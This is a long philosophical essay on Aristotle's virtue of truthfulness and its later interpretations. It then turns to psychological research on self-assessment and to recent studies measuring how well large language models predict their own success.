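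Aquinas widens the virtue while keeping Aristotle's definition. He is answering an objection based on Jerome, the fourth-century translator of the Bible, who distinguished truth of life, truth of justice and truth of doctrine. Truth of doctrine means making known the truths of a science. A teacher who explains a theorem in geometry is not describing himself, so Aquinas says that this does not belong directly to the virtue. But he adds that truths of science, "as known by us, are something concerning us". In this sense truth of doctrine can belong to the virtue, and so can any other truth by which a person shows what he knows.

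This brings the merchant's lie back within the chapter's scope. His belief that the ship has docked is a fact about him, even though the ship's arrival is not. When he tells his customers that it hasn't arrived, he misrepresents what he believes.

On this argument, every statement seems to count as self-presentation. Someone who says "It is raining" describes the weather but also presents himself as thinking so. In a passage that Brower quotes, the philosopher Donald Davidson similarly says that a liar need not intend his hearer to believe what he says, but must intend to represent himself as believing what he does not. If Davidson is right, every lie includes a lie about oneself. Brower thinks his guilty defendant is a counterexample, because the man knows that nobody will think he believes himself innocent.

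Even if Davidson is right, the argument does not show that every lie belongs to the virtue in the same way. One article earlier, Aquinas says that what a person directly intends determines the kind of virtue or vice. A brave man intends to fight well and shows his courage only as a by-product. Similarly, a man who tells his friend that it is raining usually intends to inform him about the weather, and shows his own state of mind only as a by-product. By Aquinas's rule, then, his statement should not belong directly to a virtue of self-presentation. Aquinas may accept this, because he says only that truth of doctrine can belong to the virtue and has just denied that it does so directly.

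The argument also doesn't fit Aristotle's account of truthfulness as a mean between boasting and mock modesty. The merchant misrepresents himself by claiming a belief he doesn't hold, but he doesn't make himself seem grander, as the boaster does, or humbler, as the mock-modest man does, since nobody would think more or less of him for believing that a ship is late.

Aquinas's argument works best where people esteem the knowledge itself. A man who invents facts about fevers at a sickbed misinforms the family and also passes himself off as someone who understands fevers. The *Magna Moralia* already counts a man who pretends to know what he does not know as a boaster. But not everyone who lies about a ship is a boaster in this sense.

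Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas was still writing about Aristotle's virtue. Kevin Flannery thinks he was, and that his wider account grows out of the one in the chapter, but Pinsent says that Aquinas took trouble to "retrofit" a wider idea of truth-telling into Aristotle's narrower one. Part of Pinsent's evidence is that Aquinas adds lying and hypocrisy to the two vices Aristotle opposes to the virtue, boasting and mock modesty. Pinsent suggests that lying concerns objects, boasting and mock modesty concern oneself, and hypocrisy is falsehood without words.

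This division is neater than the one in the *Summa*. Aquinas treats boasting and mock modesty as kinds of lying, so lying can't be limited to falsehoods about objects. Pinsent also says that Aristotle leaves out hypocrisy altogether, but Aristotle says people can be false in deeds and gives Spartan dress as an example. Pinsent is still right that Aquinas widened the virtue, though Aristotle wasn't his only source. *Lying and Truthfulness* (2022) describes Aquinas as using Aristotle and Cicero to supplement Augustine, and it was Cicero who had counted truth as a part of justice.

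### Two Franciscans in Toulouse

Gerald Odonis, who lectured on the *Ethics* in Toulouse about fifty years after Aquinas wrote, rejected this widening. Chen reports that Odonis also starts from Jerome's three kinds of truth but says Aristotle's virtue is none of them. For Odonis, it is a chosen habit of truly showing one's own good qualities when one ought to, without inventing greater ones or pretending to have lesser ones. It has nothing to do with the sciences, so the geometry teacher does not exercise it by explaining his theorem.

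Odonis deals with lying in a separate question and condemns every lie for three reasons. A liar misuses speech, which exists to make the truth known. His words don't match his thoughts. He also treats his hearer inhumanly, because truth is the good of the intellect, and someone who passes on a falsehood does what he can to make another person worse.

The third reason leads him to the severe conclusion that a man who could save his friend's life by lying should keep silent instead. He allows that killing can be just, since it may harm a guilty man's body for the good of souls, but he says that a lie injures truth, which is always innocent. This is hard to accept, because truth is not a person whom one can wrong, and if the injury is to the hearer, a lie that sends a murderer to the wrong house does him very little harm.

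Odonis's separation of lying from self-presentation is more convincing than his argument against lying. It lets him follow Aristotle on self-presentation without reading a theory of lying into the chapter. But he goes too far when he says that boasting and mock modesty are not properly lies unless the speaker intends to deceive others, and treats the man who boasts for no further reason as merely vain. A man who falsely says for fun that he won at Olympia may want only to be believed, but he still intends to deceive his hearers.

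Francis of Meyronnes, who lectured at the same Franciscan school shortly before Odonis, took the opposite approach. He discussed lying in a commentary on the Ten Commandments and asked whether the commandment against false witness forbids boasting and mock modesty. He therefore had to place Aristotle's two vices among lies in general.

Like Albert, he distinguishes lying from telling a lie. Anyone who speaks against his own mind is lying, but he tells a lie in the full sense only if what he says is also false. The merchant whose ship has sunk is lying without telling a lie, because he speaks against his own mind but his customers hear nothing false. This distinction explains why people hesitate over such cases. Odonis later drew it too.

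Meyronnes decides that the commandment forbids boasting only when it is contrary to truth, so it does not forbid a display of real wealth like that of Ahasuerus. Augustine assumed that every liar means to deceive someone, so Meyronnes also has to explain the man who boasts simply because he enjoys it. He says that such a man acts from vanity and seeks empty praise, and so does want to give his audience a false impression. If the man gains something by boasting and hurts nobody, Meyronnes counts the boast as a useful lie. He largely agrees with Aquinas about mock modesty, holding that it is a lie to deny one's good qualities but not to keep quiet about them.

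Meyronnes is less faithful to Aristotle than Odonis is, because he makes Aristotle's boaster fit Augustine's categories. But he explains a point Odonis misses, that a false claim about oneself wrongs the hearer in much the same way as any other false claim.

### From one's own affairs to other people's

Giovanni Pontano, a poet and the chief minister of several kings of Naples, gave the virtue a scope between the narrow and the broad readings in *The Virtues and Vices of Speech*, written at the end of the fifteenth century. He says he is discussing truth in conversation and social life, where its opposite is lying, rather than the truth sought in physics, mathematics or the law, where its opposite is error. Like Aquinas, he thinks society depends on this kind of truth.

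Pontano extends the virtue to what a person says about others because he expects people's character to be consistent. He thinks a man who says only what is true about his own affairs will also be truthful about someone else's. Aquinas had instead argued that what a person knows is itself a fact about that person.

People who are truthful about themselves are not always truthful about other things, or the reverse. A vain wrestler may exaggerate his own victories but report everyone else's accurately, because he has no vanity about theirs. A modest man may be accurate about himself and still invent stories about his neighbours. Hartshorne, May and colleagues found low correlations between different tests of honesty, which is another reason not to assume that a person with one kind of truthfulness also has the other.

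Pontano does not apply quite the same standard to both subjects either. He praises a man who understates his own deeds a little and embellishes another man's a little, provided he does both in moderation and neither conceals anything nor flatters. He also lets generals and doctors feign things in dangerous situations, and says they are not liars because they intend to do good and not to deceive. But a general who pretends to be confident in front of frightened soldiers intends to do them good by deceiving them. Pontano would do better to say that the deception is justified.

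Pontano supports his account with a compliment he says Pope Innocent VIII paid him. During peace negotiations between Naples and the papacy, some cardinals warned the pope not to trust the king of Naples. The pope replied that Pontano, at least, would not deceive them, since he had never abandoned truth.

Christian Miller defines honesty as not intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them, and he doesn't limit the facts to those about oneself. His view is close to Augustine's, because it makes the merchant dishonest whether or not the ship has sunk. Aristotle's truthfulness would be one part of honesty in this sense. Someone deciding whether to buy corn from a man needs the man to have Miller's virtue, but Aristotle's is enough for deciding how far to believe the man's account of his own skill.

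## Can a person misdescribe himself by honest mistake?

A merchant tells a corn buyer that he can spot a damp load of grain from across the quay. He believes this, but he is wrong about half the time. He claims more skill than he has, so he doesn't fit Aristotle's description of the truthful man, who claims "neither more nor less". But he doesn't seem to be a boaster either, because he isn't pretending.

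Aristotle's word for what the boaster does, *prospoieisthai*, can mean "pretend to" or simply "lay claim to", and the merchant certainly does the second. But the rest of the chapter describes people who know what they have. The man who boasts for no further purpose enjoys falsehood, which he could hardly do if he thought he was telling the truth. The man who boasts for money claims a skill whose absence is hard to detect, so he presumably knows that he lacks it. Mock-modest people seem to be avoiding display, and nobody plays down a good quality for that reason unless he thinks he has it.

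The merchant therefore does not clearly fit any of the types in the chapter on truthfulness. Aristotle discusses people who are sincerely wrong about themselves in his account of the great-souled person, four chapters earlier.

### The vain and the small-souled

In *Nicomachean Ethics* IV.3, Aristotle describes the great-souled person as someone who rightly thinks himself worthy of great things. The vain person (*chaunos*) wrongly thinks so, and the small-souled person (*mikropsychos*), whom Ross calls "unduly humble", thinks himself worthy of less than he is. A man who deserves little and knows it has neither fault, and Aristotle calls him temperate.

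Aristotle says that both the vain and the small-souled do not know themselves. He adds that people think them "only mistaken" rather than bad, because they are not malicious.

Vain people show their ignorance of themselves by attempting honourable undertakings that they are unfit for, and others find them out. A boaster who knew that he couldn't command an army would try to avoid being given one. So one way to tell whether a false claim is a pretence is to offer the man the job, though a reckless boaster might accept.

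Aristotle's argument that the small-souled person doesn't know himself is less convincing. He says that if such a man knew himself, he would desire the things he deserves, since they are good. But a general may know that he deserves the command and not want it because he is tired. Aristotle seems to assume that people generally aim at what they think they deserve, a claim he makes a few lines later.

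He also ranks these two faults in the opposite order from boasting and mock modesty. He says smallness of soul is more opposed to greatness of soul than vanity is, "for it is both commoner and worse". The difference between pretence and mistake helps explain this. A mock-modest general who says he is no strategist still knows he is one and can take command when the city needs him. A small-souled general believes he is no strategist and stays at home. Aristotle says such people hold back even from noble actions because they think themselves unworthy. Still, a vain general who accepts the command may lose the army, so smallness of soul doesn't always do more harm.

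None of this quite covers the merchant, because Aristotle is discussing what people think they deserve, above all in honour, and the merchant may want no honours for judging grain. Aristotle also says that not everyone who thinks he deserves more than he does is vain. He gives no name to a man who slightly overrates himself, or who is wrong about a skill but claims nothing great because of it. But his two chapters together suggest a division that applies to any skill, such as steering a ship.

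| | By pretence | By mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims too much** | A passenger who has never steered a ship says he is a pilot | A poor pilot believes he is the best in the harbour, and says so |
| **Claims too little** | A good pilot says he can barely steer, knowing that he steers well | A good pilot believes he can barely steer, and says so |

The two who pretend, if they do so habitually, are a boaster and a mock-modest man, while the two who are mistaken resemble the vain and the small-souled. All four would mislead a shipowner who hires by what people say about themselves, but telling them the truth about their steering could help only the two who are mistaken.

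### The man who half knows

Self-deception is hard to place in this table. Suppose a wrestler past his best has lost his last six bouts. He says he is still the strongest man in the city, blames the judges, and has stopped training with the one partner who always throws him. He is pretending if he knows he has declined, and mistaken if he believes what he says. But he avoids that partner, which suggests he suspects the truth and doesn't want to confirm it.

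Aristotle doesn't discuss this case in either chapter, but in Book III (1113b30–1114a3) he says that lawgivers punish people for ignorance they are responsible for, such as ignorance caused by drunkenness or carelessness. By the same reasoning, the wrestler may sincerely believe he is strong and still deserve blame for that belief. He overestimates himself, as the vain man does, and he wants honour, as one kind of boaster does.

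People can also underrate themselves through self-deception. A citizen who dreads public office may persuade himself that he is a poor speaker, because then he need not stand for it.

### Does truthfulness require self-knowledge?

Aristotle measures the truthful man's claims against what he has, not what he thinks he has. Taken strictly, this means that a man who is sincerely wrong about his abilities is not truthful about them. If truthfulness required only that he say what he believes, a bad pilot who called himself the best in the harbour, and believed it, would be as truthful as anyone else.

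Requiring accuracy and requiring only sincerity both give odd results. If truthfulness required accuracy, a man could lack it through bad luck. A conscientious doctor in Aristotle's time might use a worthless treatment for a fever from which most patients recover anyway, and sincerely conclude that he was good at curing it. He would have had no reliable way to discover his mistake. But if sincerity were enough, the wrestler could keep his reputation for truthfulness by making sure never to learn the truth.

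A better answer is that the truthful person must take care to find out what he is like. Aristotle's Greek gives this some support. Ross translates him as saying that the lover of truth "will avoid falsehood", but the verb is *eulabeisthai*, which means to be careful or wary of something. Someone who is wary of saying false things about himself has a reason to guard against mistakes as well as lies. Aristotle doesn't draw this conclusion, and he is probably thinking mainly of deliberate falsehood. On this answer, the doctor could be truthful but mistaken, while the wrestler would fall short because he avoids the evidence.

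### Could the truthful person be modest?

A modern dispute about modesty concerns the same question. In *The Virtues of Ignorance*, Driver (2009) counts modesty among the virtues that require a person to be ignorant of something, a view she first defended in 1989. On her account, a modest person underrates his own worth to a limited degree, despite the available evidence. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) quotes her example of Albert Einstein, who would be modest if he thought himself a great physicist but not the greatest of the twentieth century.

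Driver's account does two things that a theory of modesty should do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018). It distinguishes modesty from false modesty, since a falsely modest person knows how good he is and hides it, while a truly modest person doesn't know. It also explains why "I am modest" is such an odd thing to say. Modesty is itself a good quality, so a person who underrates his good qualities is likely to overlook it.

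Driver thinks this ignorance is a virtue because of its effects, such as reducing envy. Unlike Aristotle, she doesn't think virtue requires knowledge or good judgement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she nevertheless cites Aristotle's remark that the truthful person leans towards understatement. This gives her little support, because Aristotle is describing what the truthful person says. Exaggerations are wearisome, which is a reason to speak modestly about one's victories but not to believe that one has won fewer.

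Driver's modest person is closer to the small-souled man. Aristotle says that a man of great deserts who underrates himself would seem the most small-souled of all, "for what would he have done if they had been less?" Einstein would be a mild case, since he would still think himself a great physicist and would not give up physics. If truthfulness requires only sincerity and care, Aristotle's truthful person could make Einstein's mistake once. But he could not be disposed to keep making it against the evidence, so he could not be modest in Driver's sense.

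*A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* argues that Driver's view fails whichever kind of knowledge the modest person lacks. If the knowledge is valuable, lacking it is a defect, not part of a virtue. Someone who wants to adopt an orphan, for example, needs to know whether the child would be better off with him than with others. If the knowledge is trivial, a person can lack it and still be intellectually excellent, so the example is no objection to Aristotle. The paper adds that when a student thinks she is less clever than she is, people who care about her usually try to correct her.

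The argument is strong against serious underrating but weaker against the Einstein example. Driver could say that knowing whether one is the greatest or third greatest physicist of the century has only a little value, and that preventing envy is worth a little ignorance. The paper objects that she can't appeal to good effects here, because she uses modesty as evidence that good effects are what make a trait a virtue. This is a fair objection to her argument against Aristotle, but it doesn't show that the ignorance does more harm than good.

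Owen Flanagan, one of Driver's first critics, held in 1990 that modesty requires only that a person not overrate himself. Aristotle's truthful person meets this requirement, since a man with ten victories can believe he has ten and still be modest. Flanagan allowed that a modest person might underrate himself, but thought that ideally he wouldn't.

Flanagan's condition is too weak on its own, because a boaster can meet it. A man who has never wrestled and falsely claims an Olympic victory may have an accurate opinion of his wrestling. If modesty depended only on what people believe about themselves, he could be modest while he boasted. Flanagan would need to say how a modest person behaves as well. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* reports that Michael Winter's reply to Driver does this by treating modesty as a disposition not to voice one's accomplishments. That is close to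 Aquinas's view that the truthful person may leave some of his good qualities unmentioned.

Nicolas Bommarito, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, thinks modesty depends on what a person pays attention to. The modest person knows about his good qualities but seldom dwells on them. When he does, he tends to think of what helped him, such as good teachers, supportive parents or luck. The wrestler with ten victories could be modest in this way and still answer "ten" when a trainer asks how many he has won. He could even say "I am modest" if other people were discussing his modesty and he wanted to change the subject.

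This account is the easiest to combine with Aristotle's, because it doesn't require the modest person to think or say anything false. But truthfulness and modesty don't always occur together. A man who reports his victories exactly but spends every evening admiring them is truthful without being modest. A man who hardly thinks about his victories but invents an extra one when he wants a job is at least inattentive to his merits, though he isn't truthful.

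Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, look at a person's weaknesses instead of his strengths. They define intellectual humility as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it and that it has bad results, admitting it when appropriate, caring about it, and feeling regret rather than hostility when it comes up. In one of their examples, a well-read woman called Mary says "I don't know that book" where many people would nod as if they knew it.

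They reject the idea that humility is just an accurate opinion of oneself. A man might correctly believe that his views on current affairs are unjustified and still make pronouncements about politics as if he knew, pretending much as Aristotle's boaster does. They also think that a person can be humble without being accurate about her strengths. Their example is a woman who underrates her abilities because others belittled her throughout her childhood whenever she did well. She owns her limitations but lacks proper pride.

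Aristotle's truthful person could be humble in this sense, and in one respect he must be, since he can't pretend to know a book he hasn't read. But humility requires more than truthfulness. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a student who freely admits that he can't do mathematics or write an essay, and doesn't care. He is truthful about his limitations but doesn't own them. The belittled woman, conversely, is humble but gives a false account of her strengths by honest mistake.

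They also distinguish the trait of humility from the virtue by motive. Suppose a greedy manager trains himself to own his limitations because his company promotes humble people. He becomes humble but doesn't gain an intellectual virtue, which would require him to want knowledge. Aristotle similarly looks for truthfulness where a man has nothing to gain by it.

### How well do people know what they can do?

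Justin Kruger and David Dunning, in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar, then asked them how well they had done. In one study, 45 students answered 20 questions on logical reasoning and estimated how their scores ranked among their classmates'. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked on average at the 12th percentile, meaning they did better than about 12% of the group, but they estimated that their scores were at the 62nd. The top quarter ranked on average at the 86th percentile and estimated that their scores were at the 68th.

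Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that the skills a person needs to answer well are often the skills he needs to recognise a good answer. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* quotes their claim that poor performers' "incompetence robs them of the ability to realize it". They explained the top scorers' error differently. According to *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, good performers may judge their own work fairly well but assume that other people did equally well.

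Critics doubt the first explanation because a similar pattern can appear even when everyone has equally little insight. Suppose no student has any idea how he did, and every student guesses the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, at the 12th, will guess 50 points too high, and the top quarter, at the 86th, will guess 24 points too low. This is close to what Kruger and Dunning found, but here the weak students make bigger mistakes only because their scores are further from the common guess.

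Another problem is that luck affects test scores. A student who usually gets 14 questions right out of 20 might have a bad day and get 10. If he says he got 14, he counts both as a poor performer and as someone who overrates himself, because the same unlucky score determines both. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that a student at the very bottom of the scale can't place himself any lower, so he can only err upwards.

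*Skill and self-knowledge* avoided the problem of the unlucky score by measuring people's skill on a separate set of trials. More skilled people still overestimated themselves less, with a correlation between skill and error of −0.53 when people estimated their rank and −0.42 when they estimated their own scores. But when the researchers separated the possible causes, differences in performance explained nearly all of this pattern. Differences in insight into one's own performance had a negligible effect or slightly reduced it.

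In defence of Kruger and Dunning, *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites the later studies in their 1999 paper as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. In one of them, some students received a short lesson in logic after taking a test. The poor performers among them then gave lower and more accurate estimates of how they had done. An unlucky score doesn't explain why the lesson changed their estimates.

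The evidence therefore supports the claim that poor performers often overrate themselves, but it remains doubtful whether especially poor insight is the cause. Whatever the cause, their overrating is enough to show that honest overclaiming is probably common. It also casts some doubt on Aristotle's remark that smallness of soul is more common than vanity, though a student who misjudges his rank in logic is not claiming great honours.

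These studies cannot show that any particular student was honest. They compare people's estimates of their performance with their actual performance, so a student who knew he had done badly but gave a high estimate to save face would look the same as one who was mistaken.

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus and colleagues designed a questionnaire to catch false claims more directly. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), they asked people to rate their familiarity with a list of names, events and ideas from 0 to 6. One item in five was made up. "Cholarine", for example, appears among real scientific terms such as "photon", so anyone who says he knows it claims knowledge that nobody has.

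The invented items also help separate knowledge from a readiness to claim it. Suppose the list has 120 real items and 30 invented ones. One man claims to know 108 of the real items (90%) and 18 of the invented ones (60%). Another claims to know 72 real items (60%) and 3 invented ones (10%). The first man claims to know more of the real items, but he is also readier to claim knowledge of any item. His two rates differ by only 30 points, against 50 for the second man, who is therefore better at telling real items from invented ones.

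Such a false claim can still be an honest mistake. A man may think he remembers "cholarine" from school because it sounds like "chlorine". One way to tell mistake from pretence is to warn people that some items are fictitious, which gives a pretender a reason to be careful. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning did this in a 2015 study, *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*. People who thought they knew a lot about a subject claimed to know more of its invented terms, and the warning did not weaken this connection. This suggests that many of them assumed they must have met the terms because they thought they knew the subject well, and were not trying to impress anybody.

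The questionnaire is much less useful for detecting mock modesty. A man who knows what a photon is but says he has never heard of it gives the same answer as a man who hasn't, and no invented item can expose him.

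## How accurately do AI systems judge their own abilities?

Kruger and Dunning's students each took a test and estimated one result. Researchers can ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict its success on each of a thousand tasks, then have it attempt them all and compare the predictions with the results. They can also hide the predictions from the model while it works. The comparison measures overclaiming and understating, but it can't show whether a wrong prediction is a mistake or a pretence.

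### Gap, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model predicts its chance of success on each of ten programming tasks, then succeeds at six. The signed gap is its average prediction minus its success rate. The model overclaimed if the gap is positive and understated its ability if the gap is negative.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate at each level of confidence, so that it succeeds at about 90% of the tasks it rates at 90%. To measure this, researchers often group predictions by confidence and find the difference between confidence and success rate in each group. The calibration error is the average of these differences, ignoring their sign and giving larger groups more weight.

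Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks one can do from tasks one can't. A common measure is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the model gave the success the higher rating, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random ratings would average 0.5.

A model can have no gap between its average prediction and its success rate and still have no discrimination. Suppose it rates five of the ten tasks at 90% and the other five at 30%, and succeeds at three in each group. Its average prediction and its success rate are both 60%, but it did no better on the tasks it rated higher. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher rating in 6 pairs, the lower rating in 6, and the same rating in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the score is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5.

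| Predictions on the ten tasks | Signed gap | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five and 30% on five, with three successes in each group | 0 | 30 points | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six successes and 80% on the four failures | +29 points | 35 points | 1 |

The model that assigns every task a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help users decide which tasks to give it. The model that assigns either 95% or 80% overclaims badly, yet a user who knew how its estimates related to its results could give it only the tasks it rated at 95%, and it would succeed at all of them. A report that a model is "overconfident" therefore omits how well its estimates separate the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

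### Predicting success before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They told each model not to solve the task yet, warned it that a later failure would be a very costly mistake, and asked for a percentage. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

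The newest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Claude models with greater general ability overestimated themselves less, but this was not true of the Llama or GPT models.

Some of these models normally reason in hidden text before they answer, so they could have solved a short task there before making a prediction. The researchers switched this reasoning off, which made the predictions genuine but may also have made them less accurate.

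In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine paid contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. A correct program earned a dollar and a faulty one cost a dollar. The model had a 50% chance of being able to do any given task, so it would break even on average if it accepted everything or nothing, and would average 50 cents per contract if it had perfect foresight. Each model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out, and was told that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

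Claude Sonnet 3.5 grew more selective, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. But its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptances did, and it got no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, so it earned more mainly by refusing more. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptances, and its profit stayed near zero. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average predicted chance of success was above 50%.

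Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. All of the models were also somewhat averse to risk. Their bad decisions therefore came from overestimating their chances rather than from recklessness.

Working on a task does not reliably help an AI system judge its chances of success. In a test on long software repairs, ten models could each take up to 70 actions and were asked for a new estimate after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded, but also rose slowly on repairs that failed. Only GPT 4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Models with their hidden reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

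Part of any such gap may come from the test, since a model that rightly predicted success will seem to have overestimated itself if the benchmark's checks reject its correct program. Barkan and colleagues did not compare the models with human programmers, so their results do not show whether people would have judged their own chances better.

### Hard tasks and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on several kinds of question, including trivia, science, reading passages and logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance test. For most kinds, a model answered first and then estimated the chance that its answer was right. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on the logic puzzles, but nearly all were underconfident on the science and reading questions.

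These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also designed a test that varied only difficulty. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American government life tables give the real chance for any guess.

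On the hardest version, guessing within one year, the models' average stated chance of success was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%, so they overclaimed by 24.6 points. On the easiest version, guessing within 20 years, their average stated chance was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%, so they understated their ability by 11.5 points.

Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues think it arises because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If confidence stays about the same across tests, it will be too high on hard ones and too low on easy ones. Kruger and Dunning's pattern could arise in a similar way if people of different abilities made about the same guess about how well they did. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends partly on how hard the test is, so the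 9-point gap is not a fixed property of these models.

The five models sold as reasoning models, among them o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better on the life-expectancy questions than the six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models stated an average chance of 53.5%, when the real chance was 54.2%. The chat models stated 66.5%, when the real chance was 52.8%. Reasoning gave no such advantage in the software repairs, perhaps because a model can work out a probability about lifespans from facts it has learned, while its chance of fixing a particular fault is much harder to calculate.

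Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, gave twelve models 38 kinds of task, divided into a standard set and a hard set. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with several other things, including its ability and the effort the task took. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the model's accuracy. They reversed the effort scale so that high effort counted as a low estimate of success. The table gives the gaps for six of the models, in percentage points.

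| Model | Confidence, standard tasks | Confidence, hard tasks | Effort, standard tasks | Effort, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | +19.6 | −16.9 | −6.0 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | +10.8 | +37.2 | +1.5 | +25.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10.2 | +34.0 | +1.8 | +8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +15.7 | +33.1 | +3.0 | +15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25.2 | +49.2 | −11.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | +40.8 | +62.9 | +4.7 | +17.4 |

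Judging by their confidence ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only one of the twelve models that underrated itself on the standard tasks, and only slightly. All twelve overrated themselves on the hard tasks. The exact size of each gap means little, because a rating of 7 out of 10 is not a prediction of 70%, but every model overrated itself more on the hard tasks than on the standard ones.

The negative gaps for effort are weak evidence of understating, because saying that a task took a lot of effort doesn't imply that the attempt failed. For most models, though, effort distinguished successes from failures at least as well as confidence did.

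Bhattacharyya and colleagues also let some models decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it first rated the effort it expected to need and could then decline, it got 39.4% of the questions it answered right. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved under the same arrangement, from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it made little use of them in deciding when to decline.

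### Why do models overclaim?

Developers train a chatbot in at least two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

The second stage of training seems to cause much of the calibration error. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six openly available models before and after this stage, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The further training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points of error. These figures come from the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. When the researchers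 asked the models directly for their confidence, the base models were again better calibrated overall.

One proposed reason is that people prefer confident answers to hesitant ones. If so, training on their preferences will make models sound more confident, whether or not they are right more often. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite supporting research, which found that reward models, the programs that stand in for human judges during training, often favour confident answers regardless of whether they are correct.

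Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the model's own turn of a conversation or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence across the six models was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn, depending on how they asked. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in that case, by about 8 to 22 points.

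They did this for all four options on each question. Only one option can be correct, so the four chances should add up to 100%. With the answers in the model's own turn, the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked. With the answers in the user's turn, they ranged from about 135% to 243%.

The researchers call this "ownership bias" and suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it has produced, since it would otherwise have produced something else. That trust would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers supplied every option in turn, so most of the answers were not ones the model would have picked. The experiment shows that an answer's place in the conversation affects confidence, which is a slightly weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. It still suggests an easy remedy, which is to paste the model's answer back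 as if the user had written it and then ask how likely it is to be right.

Another explanation, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention briefly, concerns how developers grade models. They cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, which argues that grading without credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it guesses every time, it can expect to score 20 points and make about 80 false statements, whereas it scores nothing if it always says "I don't know". Developers who train or select models by such scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

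A penalty for mistakes would change the incentive. If a right answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost one, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would lose 0.6 of a point on average (0.2 − 0.8), and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance was above 50%. The contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered had these terms, and the models still accepted too many at first because they overestimated their chances. So a penalty during the test is not enough if the model can't tell when it is likely to be wrong. Nine contracts are probably too few to teach it this, but a penalty throughout training might.

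The grading argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it is weaker at explaining why they state high confidence. A model that guesses and adds "I'm about 20% sure" gets the same mark as one that guesses and sounds certain, so tests of this kind neither reward nor discourage false certainty.

### Does a self-report describe the model that gives it?

A student who says he finds logic hard may be repeating what everybody says about logic, so his remark could be true without coming from any knowledge of himself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked whether language models do the same by asking them about themselves and about AI systems in general.

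The researchers used nine evaluations, mostly of conduct, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In that evaluation, they measured how often each model did this in different academic subjects and asked it to predict the rates. Across all nine evaluations, the correlation between a model's predicted and actual rates averaged only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. When the researchers showed them the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, with a correlation of 0.35.

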